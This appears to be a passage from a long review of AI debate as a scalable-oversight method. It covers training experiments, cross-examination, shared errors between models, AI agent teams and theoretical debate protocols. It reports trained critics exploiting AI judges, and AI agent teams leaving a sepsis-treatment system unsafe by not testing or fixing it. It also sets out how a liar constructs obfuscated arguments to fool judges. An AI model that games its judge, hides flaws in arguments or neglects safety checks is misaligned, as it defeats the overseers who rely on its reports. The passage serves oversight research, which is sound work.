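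Answers can improve this way because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. The table shows four invented judges, in each case assuming that 75% of answers are right.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploitation | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 80% |
| Critic discredits many answers | 45% | 5% | 40 points | 57.5% |
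| Critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 25% |
| Single player always wins | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 75% |

In the second row, the judge is much less accurate than in the first, but a right answer still earns 40 points more on average than a wrong one, so the proposer has just as much reason to solve the problem. The judge in the last row is more accurate but teaches the proposer nothing. Experiments that rank structures by judge accuracy, as those with human debaters did, could therefore favour the wrong structure for training.

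A harsh critic still causes problems. If the developers also wanted to use the debates to check answers after training, the second judge would reject more than half of the correct answers. If the critic kept improving, the results in the second row could come to match those in the third.

Kenton and colleagues think the most important difference between the two experiments was that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and its judge could already assess them well. The other team had limited its model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words), which Kenton and colleagues consider an artificial way to make the task harder. Their own model had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticize solutions. They also used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the model's parameters.

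The critic also had more freedom in the other experiment. It always spoke last, and in one version it could first appear to agree and then attack when the proposer could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues imposed word limits because they had seen their own critic dominate the debate. They now consider exploitation the default result of debate training with current models unless the rules restrict the players. The two experiments' results are therefore largely consistent on what an unrestricted critic learns. They differ more on how much this harms the proposer, though chance may explain part of that difference because the smaller experiment has only one reported run for each structure.

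### Does the critic have to learn?

The case for self-play assumes that the critic must improve along with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this assumption in 2026 without training any models. It used best-of-n selection, which keeps whichever of n answers the judge scores highest. Khan and colleagues used the same method for their best-of-16 debaters. A larger n selects more strongly for answers the judge scores highly.

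For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of every solution and, in the longest debates, 20 rebuttals to every criticism. That is more than 50,000 texts per question, at a cost of about $500. With such a collection, they could calculate the effect of selection without generating new answers each time. If the judge ranks N answers from worst (1) to best (N), the chance that best-of-n selection picks the answer with rank k is

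(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the n answers drawn ranks above k, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below k. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers could apply the same selection to the critic, choosing the criticisms that most lowered the judge's score, and so vary the pressure on each side separately.

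The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker open model as the judge, on 28 questions. These were programming problems, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. On the programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge liked lowered accuracy without a critic. Adding a critic corrected this, but selecting the most damaging criticisms made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks.

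In a follow-up, most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many criticisms of the same solution. Choosing the harshest criticism helped noticeably only on programming problems with a rebuttal. Several ordinary criticisms may therefore be more useful than a single very strong one, at least at this level of pressure.

This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than the single player, and they concluded that training both sides together was essential. Both results may be right, because the proposers faced different kinds of pressure. Best-of-n selection can only choose among answers the model already produces, while a model trained over many steps can develop new behaviors, including ways to get past a critic that never changes.

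Training also lets a habit spread from one question to others. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the AI judge carried over from the training problems to new ones better than rewards for true answers did. They suggest that an AI judge may make the same mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, exploiting the judge generalizes more easily than solving the problems. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selection done separately for each question cannot reproduce this effect.

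Other differences could also matter. Arcadia's debaters had no private reasoning, so its critics sometimes made several false accusations before they found a real flaw, and by then the judge might no longer believe them. On half of the ten programming problems, selecting stronger criticisms did help, because the best critics found an input that made the program fail. On one problem, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and selecting more damaging criticisms made the results worse.

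The rebuttal increased accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate. The debaters and judges were the same across tasks, so the change in ranking came from the task. An experiment with people could lead to misleading advice for the same reason if it included only one kind of question.

### The advantages that survive training

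The benefit of hearing a second side has held up best under training among the advantages first found without it. In experiments with hidden stories, debate's lead over consultancy grew as both were trained. In mathematics, debate kept the judge useful for longer than a single player did, but only when the critic was limited. The finding that a single criticism is enough also held with the standard judge, but not with the weakened one. None of the experiments trained debaters under the open-ended rules that Michael and colleagues used with people, which let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop.

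Every judge in these training experiments was an AI, so it is less clear whether these advantages would hold with human judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to judge the training of their successors, while people design the rules and check samples of the results. They also suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will eventually find the judge's flaws unless something in the process prevents it. The mathematics results show that debate can delay this, but the proposer and critic appeared to stop improving well before training ended, so the results do not show what would happen if both kept getting stronger.

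Voudouris, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a human judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy, which work if the jurors make different mistakes but can make matters worse if they share the same bias. The eight votes in the mathematics experiment all came from the same model, so they reduced random variation but could not correct an error common to all eight.

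Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges. With weighted voting, the accuracy of human panels rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while no panel of AI judges improved significantly. The debaters had not trained against any of these panels, so it is still unknown whether a panel would help once a model had learned what persuades the judges.

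## Rules that depend on what people or machines can do

Some debate rules work only because of a trait that people have and machines lack, or the reverse. People, for example, need time to invent a lie. Experimenters can copy a language model halfway through a debate, which they can't do with a person, but two copies may make the same mistakes. Replacing people with machines can therefore break some rules and make others work that failed with people.

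### Catching a human liar

Irving and Askell built a website where two people debated whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the picture. The debaters drew rectangles on it to point out supposed details, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that had to be true. In informal play, the honest debater won most of the time by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel could settle it.

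The judge could also find the liar much more easily by asking both sides to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. An honest debater looking at a puppy can list its floppy ears and the bricks beside it, while a liar who claims it is a cat has to invent each detail and may struggle to do so quickly. This rule might look excellent in an experiment with people, but a language model writes an invented detail about as quickly as a real one.

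Irving and Askell therefore saw the trick as a way to ruin the experiment. The trick might still expose a model whose invented details contradict each other, but the rule would then depend on consistency rather than speed.

Tone of voice, eye contact and hesitation can also reveal that a person is lying. Irving and Askell limited the judge's part in their first expert debate to hide these signs, and because of that limit, the layperson's misunderstanding went uncorrected. Machines don't show these signs, so a judge could question them freely.

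Michael and colleagues showed the judge each round's speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay could have revealed who was lying. Consultancy has only one adviser, so a long delay could still have given away a lie. If it did, human consultancy looked better than it should have, and debate's measured ten-point lead with people was too small. However, participants could log in and take their turns at different times, so delays would have been hard to interpret.

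Neither team measured how much these signs helped judges. The claim that a rule based on them would fail with machines rests only on argument, but the argument is strong for eye contact and tone of voice, since a written debate between AIs has neither.

### Questioning an earlier copy

OpenAI's debates about physics had a different problem. Dishonest debaters could shift the meaning of a word. In one debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, which makes the tub overflow. The remaining ice does displace more water than before, but the iceberg as a whole, including the air, does not. "The iceberg" meant the ice alone if the opponent questioned the increase, and the ice and the air together if the opponent questioned the overflow. Each argument could have only 250 characters, so the honest debater had little room to explain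 the switch.

Barnes and Christiano responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. They illustrate it with a debate over how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says there are nine. The debate then narrows to the claim that five of them are no larger than 10, although only four are: 2, 3, 5 and 7. To reach five, the dishonest debater needs there to be three primes up to 5, which is true, and two more "between 5 and 10".

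If "between" includes 5, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but 7 is the only prime left. The argument works only if "between" includes 5 when the debater counts the primes and excludes it when the debater adds the totals.

The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, taken from the moment the opponent wrote the claim, to define "between 5 and 10" with mathematical symbols. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater can then attack the claim that this range contains two primes. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

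Asking the opponent directly would be less effective, because the debate might by then have revealed which step was under attack, and the opponent could choose the meaning that helped its case. The earlier copy doesn't have that information. The questioning also happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes an answer.

With a language model, experimenters can make the copy by deleting the later part of the transcript. They can also repeat the question. The rules allow about ten attempts, and the debater picks the most useful answer. If a copy contradicts the opponent's current position half the time, the probability of at least one contradiction in ten attempts is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

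Repeated questions can also hurt an honest debater. If an honest model answers carelessly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one careless answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the dishonest side could show that answer to the judge. In the toy model, this raises *a*, the chance that a false attack succeeds. Cross-examination therefore needs debaters that are consistent as well as easy to copy.

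Barnes and Christiano report a proof that cross-examination raises the theoretical limit of what debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The debater being questioned must be a copy that knows nothing about the later debate. The two debaters must also be copies of each other, so that the honest one can predict the dishonest one's answers and ask the question that exposes it. Such predictions are harder for two human experts, who know much less about each other.

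Barnes and Christiano devised two ways for people to imitate this. In one, if an opponent gives an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the round in question, the opponent commits to the answer, and both sides continue from there. A debater who expected to lose could go back repeatedly, so the method works only if both people want the experiment to succeed.

The other method uses teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed a definition, the opponent's absent partner reads only the early part of the debate, including any notes, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from the partner who had read less. A correct guess wins the debate. One reader of the proposal pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expected to lose could benefit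 from a groundless challenge.

Barnes and Christiano had not tested the version with teams. They found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but report no accuracy figures with and without it. Cross-examination clearly depends on copying, but only argument supports the claim that it would change a ranking of structures. An experiment with people could easily undervalue it, because people can't be copied and have to play a complicated game instead.

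Training could cause the opposite error, making a rule that works for people fail for machines. Cross-examination encourages a debater to be consistent with its own earlier copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and Christiano compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must choose the same move with no secret way to coordinate. Any method that lets teammates match each other also lets the other team predict them. They suspect that the game has no stable solution, which could make training erratic. Cross-examination also has limited use against obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater has to know where to look for the flaw.

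### Two debaters with the same blind spots

Two copies of a model have the same general ability, whereas experimenters have to search for two equally skilled people. But the copies may also share false beliefs. This is less of a problem in debate with assigned answers, where one side has to argue for the right answer even if neither copy believes it. In proposer-critic debate, the critic may agree with the proposer, so a shared mistake can go unchallenged.

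This could reverse the ranking of debate structures. Two people with different backgrounds might do best under proposer-critic rules, because one notices what the other misses. Two copies of the same AI model might do better with assigned answers, which guarantee an objection.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will accept the same false claim. If the first accepts false claims with probability p₁, the second does so with probability p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept a given false claim with probability

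p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the proposer and the critic have the same error rate p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the critic misses a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the proposer's errors. With an error rate of 20%, the critic misses 20% of the proposer's errors if the two make errors independently, 44% if the correlation is 0.3, and all of them if the correlation is 1.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured this correlation between different roles played by a single model. The correlation between an advocate and a skeptic ranged from 0.29 on one set of questions to 0.98 on another. At an error rate of 20%, the skeptic would miss 43% of the advocate's errors in the first case and 99% in the second. A copy told to be skeptical can therefore be a useful critic on some tasks and nearly useless on others.

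Different models share many errors too, which limits how much using two of them would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, as did models from the same company. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong answers, which would attract people as well.

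Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing model families. They had 15 open models assess fixed claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates varied so much that choosing an accurate critic mattered more than choosing an unrelated one. The models judged claims separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether arguing would have revealed their mistakes.

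A reversal also requires people to share fewer errors than machines do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

The people and the models answered different questions, so this apparently large difference could be misleading. Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so the errors of two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1, even if the forecasters shared no particular misconception. Researchers would have to give both groups the same questions to find out whether people are more independent.

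In other experiments, several models discuss a question and then vote. Researchers often call this debate too, although it has no separate judge and no assigned sides. Even copies of a single model can correct each other this way. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), discussions among three copies led to 804 corrections and 251 changes for the worse.

Discussion can also make shared errors harder to notice, because a supervisor who sees unanimous agreement has little reason to look further. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that discussion improved only slightly on an initial majority vote and consistently increased the share of questions on which all three models gave the same wrong answer. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed discussions and found that 65 failed because the models reinforced each other's false assumptions.

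Mixed groups are not a reliable solution either. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that combined two models did worse than the better of the two single-model teams in six of eight comparisons. Adding a weaker model can hurt a team's performance more than its different perspective helps.

Researchers have thus shown that models share errors, but not that this makes a different structure best for machines than for people.

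### Advisers that may change their minds

In debate with fixed answers, a debater must keep arguing even after realizing the opponent is right. This may suit a competitive human debater better than a model trained to be honest, which might do more good by conceding. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a cooperative alternative. Two models start with different answers and look for the crux of their disagreement, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then decides.

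The test used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which one adviser was right and the other wrong. The advisers were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were right about 20% of the time on their own. Their average accuracy across all conditions was 62.1% with disagreement resolution, 57.0% when they read two independent explanations, and 49.2% with debate.

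However, a judge who always chose the stronger adviser's original answer would have scored 64.6%. To check whether disagreement resolution simply favored the stronger adviser, Jiang and colleagues also selected questions so that each adviser was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, with an average accuracy of about 59% against 42%. Always trusting one adviser would give about 50% on these questions. Disagreement resolution did better than that, but debate did worse, which makes debate a weak baseline here.

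The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases checked. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the advisers changed their answers in the right direction. The table shows the share of moves in which each adviser gave up its current answer, calculated from the published frequencies.

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
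|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

A model's willingness to concede is useful only if it concedes mainly when it is wrong. GPT-4o conceded nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong, so the judge could learn almost nothing from its concessions. Kimi K2 was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. This difference helps explain why disagreement resolution beat debate by 21 points with GLM and Kimi but by only four with GPT-4o and Claude. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude did about 19 points worse with disagreement resolution than when they explained their answers separately, with either judge.

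Which method worked better also depended on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judges but about three points lower for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from watching two sides argue, while weaker judges benefit when the advisers settle the matter themselves.

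The method comes from human mediation, but no people took part in the experiment. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether human advisers would concede less often than models, or whether debate would work better for them. The claim that machines' cooperative disposition changes the ranking is supported only by argument.

That disposition may not last either. Jiang and colleagues did not train the advisers, and they assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably. Training can override instructions, as it did for the critic in the mathematics experiment. If training rewarded advisers whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, they could learn to agree on a plausible answer whether or not it was true.

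### Naming someone responsible

Oversight can also take place inside a team of AI agents that divide up a task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked why such teams behave less safely than a single agent running the same model. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

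Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the lowest possible average cost per patient was $1,445, and the agents had to either miss patients or exceed the budget. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent, but only about one point lower for teams running the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

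Srinivasan and colleagues tried having separate reviewers, fellow programmers, or the manager approve each piece of work, and telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked much better on this task but hardly helped when the teams built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation.

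The table shows how many points each change added to the team's safety score, averaged over five Claude models. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
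| Single agent in place of the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from group chat on the sepsis task and from a safety lead alone on the news task were not statistically significant. Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable approach, although it did not fully close the gap on the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves things for somebody else to fix. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system and, when they found a failure, less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. The 76% figure is a statistical association, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not the behaviour.

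A reviewer could reject one piece of work, but the safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could repair it. In a debate, a critic who sees only one step of a long argument might be in the same position as the reviewer, and miss a problem that arises from how the steps fit together.

People also leave problems to others. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on bystanders in emergencies and on the decisions that led to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. But they tested only teams of Claude models, so they haven't shown whether review would also fail, and a safety lead also help, in human teams. The causes may differ too. A human engineer might stay silent to avoid blame, while the models may have stayed within their assigned tasks because developers train them to follow instructions closely. If so, a safety lead could help both kinds of team, but rewarding members for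 reporting problems might do little in a team of models.

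## False arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate lets an efficient judge settle any problem in PSPACE. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and puts no limit on the computing this takes.

Human and machine debaters both have limits. When OpenAI's researchers had people debate physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a flaw that neither side could find. Theorists have since designed several protocols, or sets of rules, for debaters with limited computing power. The protocols are based on different assumptions about what the debaters can compute, so the best one in theory depends on who is debating.

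### One path through a huge argument

The proof treats an argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, each claim branches into the subclaims that support it, and the branches end in claims simple enough for the judge to check. A debate follows only one path from top to bottom.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes, and a small range is enough to show it. There are six primes from 1 to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose a liar says there are seven. Each round, the liar must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and the honest debater picks which half to dispute.

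1. The liar counts four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The honest debater disputes the count for 9 to 16.
2. The liar counts one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The honest debater disputes the count for 13 to 16.
3. The liar counts one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. The honest debater disputes the count for 15 to 16.
4. The liar says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and the liar loses.

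The judge has checked a few sums and a single number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all the numbers up to 2²⁰⁰ would take 200 rounds.

The honest debater's job is much harder, because choosing the right half requires knowing the true counts. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers up to 2ⁿ. For n = 200, a computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years. A debater who guessed instead would find the liar's mistake in one in 16 debates in the small example, and practically never in the large one.

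### How a liar can hide a flaw

By 2020, the OpenAI researchers had found rules against most of the tricks their human debaters used. To stop debaters from dodging questions, they made both sides list their claims and then argue about one claim at a time. They also changed the scoring to penalize overconfidence, because rewarding whoever is closer to the outcome can favour liars. If an event has a 98% chance of happening and a liar says 99.99%, the liar will beat an honest debater who says 98% in 98% of cases.

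Barnes and Christiano could not stop one other trick, which they call an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020). This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Suppose a false argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one hidden flaw. If the judge checks one step at random, the false argument loses 1% of the time and wins the other 99%. An honest argument of the same length would win every time, so honesty raises the chance of winning by only one percentage point. If the judge also misjudges 2% of steps, the honest argument wins 98% of the time and the false one about 97%. An experiment would need roughly 4,000 debates about each argument to have a good chance of detecting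 that difference.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because true conclusions sometimes need long arguments too. An honest debater may object that an obfuscated argument must contain a mistake they can't locate, but a dishonest debater can make the same objection to an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, then "if A, then F" is false, because F is false. If A is false, then "if A, then F" counts as true by the rules of logic. Whichever one the honest debater challenges, the liar can split it in a similar way. After seven rounds, the complete argument would have 128 steps, one of them false, but the liar only has to write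 down the few steps the debate reaches.

They also built argument trees of this kind for physics problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the trick would work for every physics question they had studied. The honest arguments were not much easier to judge. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the tree was filled in. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

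An expert can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw in the argument for it, because the expert's reasons may have little to do with the argument's steps. A physicist may recognize the right answer from long experience with similar problems. That experience may not help find the flaw if a liar has broken the argument down for a layperson into steps the physicist finds unfamiliar.

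This is evidence that people can construct such arguments, but Barnes and Christiano don't report how often the arguments fooled judges. They were also less sure that the trick helps a liar in ordinary free-form debates, where there are easier ways to cause confusion. Barnes later suggested that the honest debaters might have done better with arguments that relied more on independent pieces of evidence.

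### Would AI debaters find the flaw?

In the comments on the 2020 post, a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. One of the researchers replied that nobody had tested this systematically, and that models might be able to use a strategy that people aren't naturally good at. If so, experiments with people could make debate look safer than it is, because a model trained to win could learn to produce convincing obfuscated arguments routinely, even if human liars rarely do.

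AI might also be better at finding the flaws. A model can examine all 100 steps without getting tired. Suppose it recognizes the flawed step 90% of the time but also objects to 5% of the sound steps. It would raise about six objections on average, and if it picked one at random, it would attack the real flaw about 18% of the time. That is far better than the 1% chance of finding the flaw by picking any step at random, though the liar would still usually win. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that false alarms matter as much as missed flaws in a long argument.

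More capable debaters don't necessarily solve the problem, because the liar only needs statements that neither debater can settle, and can choose harder ones as both debaters improve. Better debaters should do well against flaws that people miss through carelessness, but they may do no better than people against flaws that are hard for any debater of their level to find.

Barnes and Christiano concluded on theoretical grounds that limited debaters can reliably establish answers only to problems in MA. A problem is in this class if a correct answer has a short proof that an efficient judge can check, using random numbers if needed. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE.

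In a 2021 interview, Daniel Filan asked Barnes how anyone could know whether rules that hold up against people would also hold up against powerful AI. Barnes did not expect strong assurance, but hoped for principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies. The later protocols are attempts to provide such arguments.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires one debater to write out every step of the argument in advance. The opponent then points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A person must be able to judge each step directly.

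Their example is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater searches for studies, discards those with clear flaws, and records the reason for each decision. Where people might disagree, it also predicts their opinions, for instance that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If the opponent objects to this prediction, human raters look at that one study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

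This prevents the obfuscated arguments described above. In a 100-step argument, the honest opponent can check all 100 steps, because anyone who can predict human judgments can evaluate each of them. The liar can't hide a flaw in a step that is too hard to evaluate, because such a step is against the rules.

The protocol is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater can beat a liar with unlimited computing power while using only slightly more than it takes to carry out the full argument. The strongest version also cross-examines independent copies. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

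If human answers vary, the protocol also requires that the conclusion not depend too strongly on them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number K: if the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion changes by at most K points. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². Even a constant number of judgments can be large. With the numbers used in the published protocol, K = 1 would require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though proofs of this kind often use much larger numbers than necessary.

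The main objection to this protocol is that the debater has to write out the whole argument. That may be possible for a review of 50 studies. But if each claim rests on ten others and the argument is 12 levels deep, the debater would have to write a trillion steps. Original debate was attractive because debaters could explore an argument that large without writing it all down. The newer protocol also requires debaters to predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much.

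### Putting a probability on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that are too long to write out. One debater, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The estimator does not have to find the flaw.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the main claim.
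2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim.
5. In the last round, a human judgment settles the remaining claim.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low. Suppose the estimator gives the main claim a 30% chance, but then gives probabilities for the subclaims that imply 90%. A prover who had said 30% was too low gains points, and one who had said it was too high loses them. Each round is worth more points than the last, so an honest prover who loses points early can recover them when the estimator finally contradicts itself or a person.

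An estimator facing the 100-step argument can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. It can then consistently give every step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion no chance. The prover now has to find a step where the 99% estimate is far off. Only the flawed step qualifies, and the prover doesn't know which one it is. On any other step the estimate is off by just one percentage point, so a dishonest prover gains almost nothing by choosing it.

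However, a dishonest estimator can say the same about an honest 100-step argument. Even though every step is true, the honest prover can show only that each 99% estimate should have been 100%. The protocol can't efficiently distinguish the two cases, so its usefulness depends on a condition called stability.

An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee a wrong conclusion. If the conclusion instead depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

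An honest prover can secure a minimum expected reward against any estimator if it can find a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it. If the prover lies, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward low, even when the argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness, since the protocol may reject true claims without it, but not for safety.

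"Comparable" can still mean a large difference. In the proof, the estimator's work grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 100, so the prover has to split claims into a few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires knowing the right answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

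The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a debate may reach the wrong answer on some of them. It assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium in game theory. To approximate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update of the prover. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the guarantee described here is from the corrected version of July 2026.

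### Does this solve the original problem?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, where Barnes praised the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020, which were about telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look just like them. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated stops dishonest debaters, but it also rejects many honest arguments.

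Jacob Pfau replied that the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. Before the new protocol, it was unclear whether an honest debater with limited computing power could defend against an obfuscated argument at all. Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. The announcement leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments.

The two sides therefore mostly agree on what the theorem proves but disagree about how much of the original problem it solves, and on that point Barnes has a strong case. The 2020 post used the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Efficient tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A liar can claim that there are no factors below some number X and none above it, and the honest side can't say which claim is false. The estimator can now respond with probabilities. But an honest proof that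 the test works may also be a long chain in which every step matters, and the new protocol has no efficient way to accept it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use Lean for mathematical claims and save the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That would help with RSA-2048, but not with a long physical or legal argument that depends on every step and can't be written as a formal proof.

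In the same discussion, Irving explained that the two debaters must have similar abilities. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may understand an argument that the estimator can't follow. Two copies of one model come close to meeting this condition, but two human experts with different training may not. An experiment with people could therefore make this protocol look worse than it would be with AI.

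There is little evidence about how prover-estimator debate performs in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play both roles on the QuALITY stories. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way training works. But the debates were short, and they did not test arguments with hidden flaws. The results show that the protocol is hard to train with small models, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop capable models from obfuscating.

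### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

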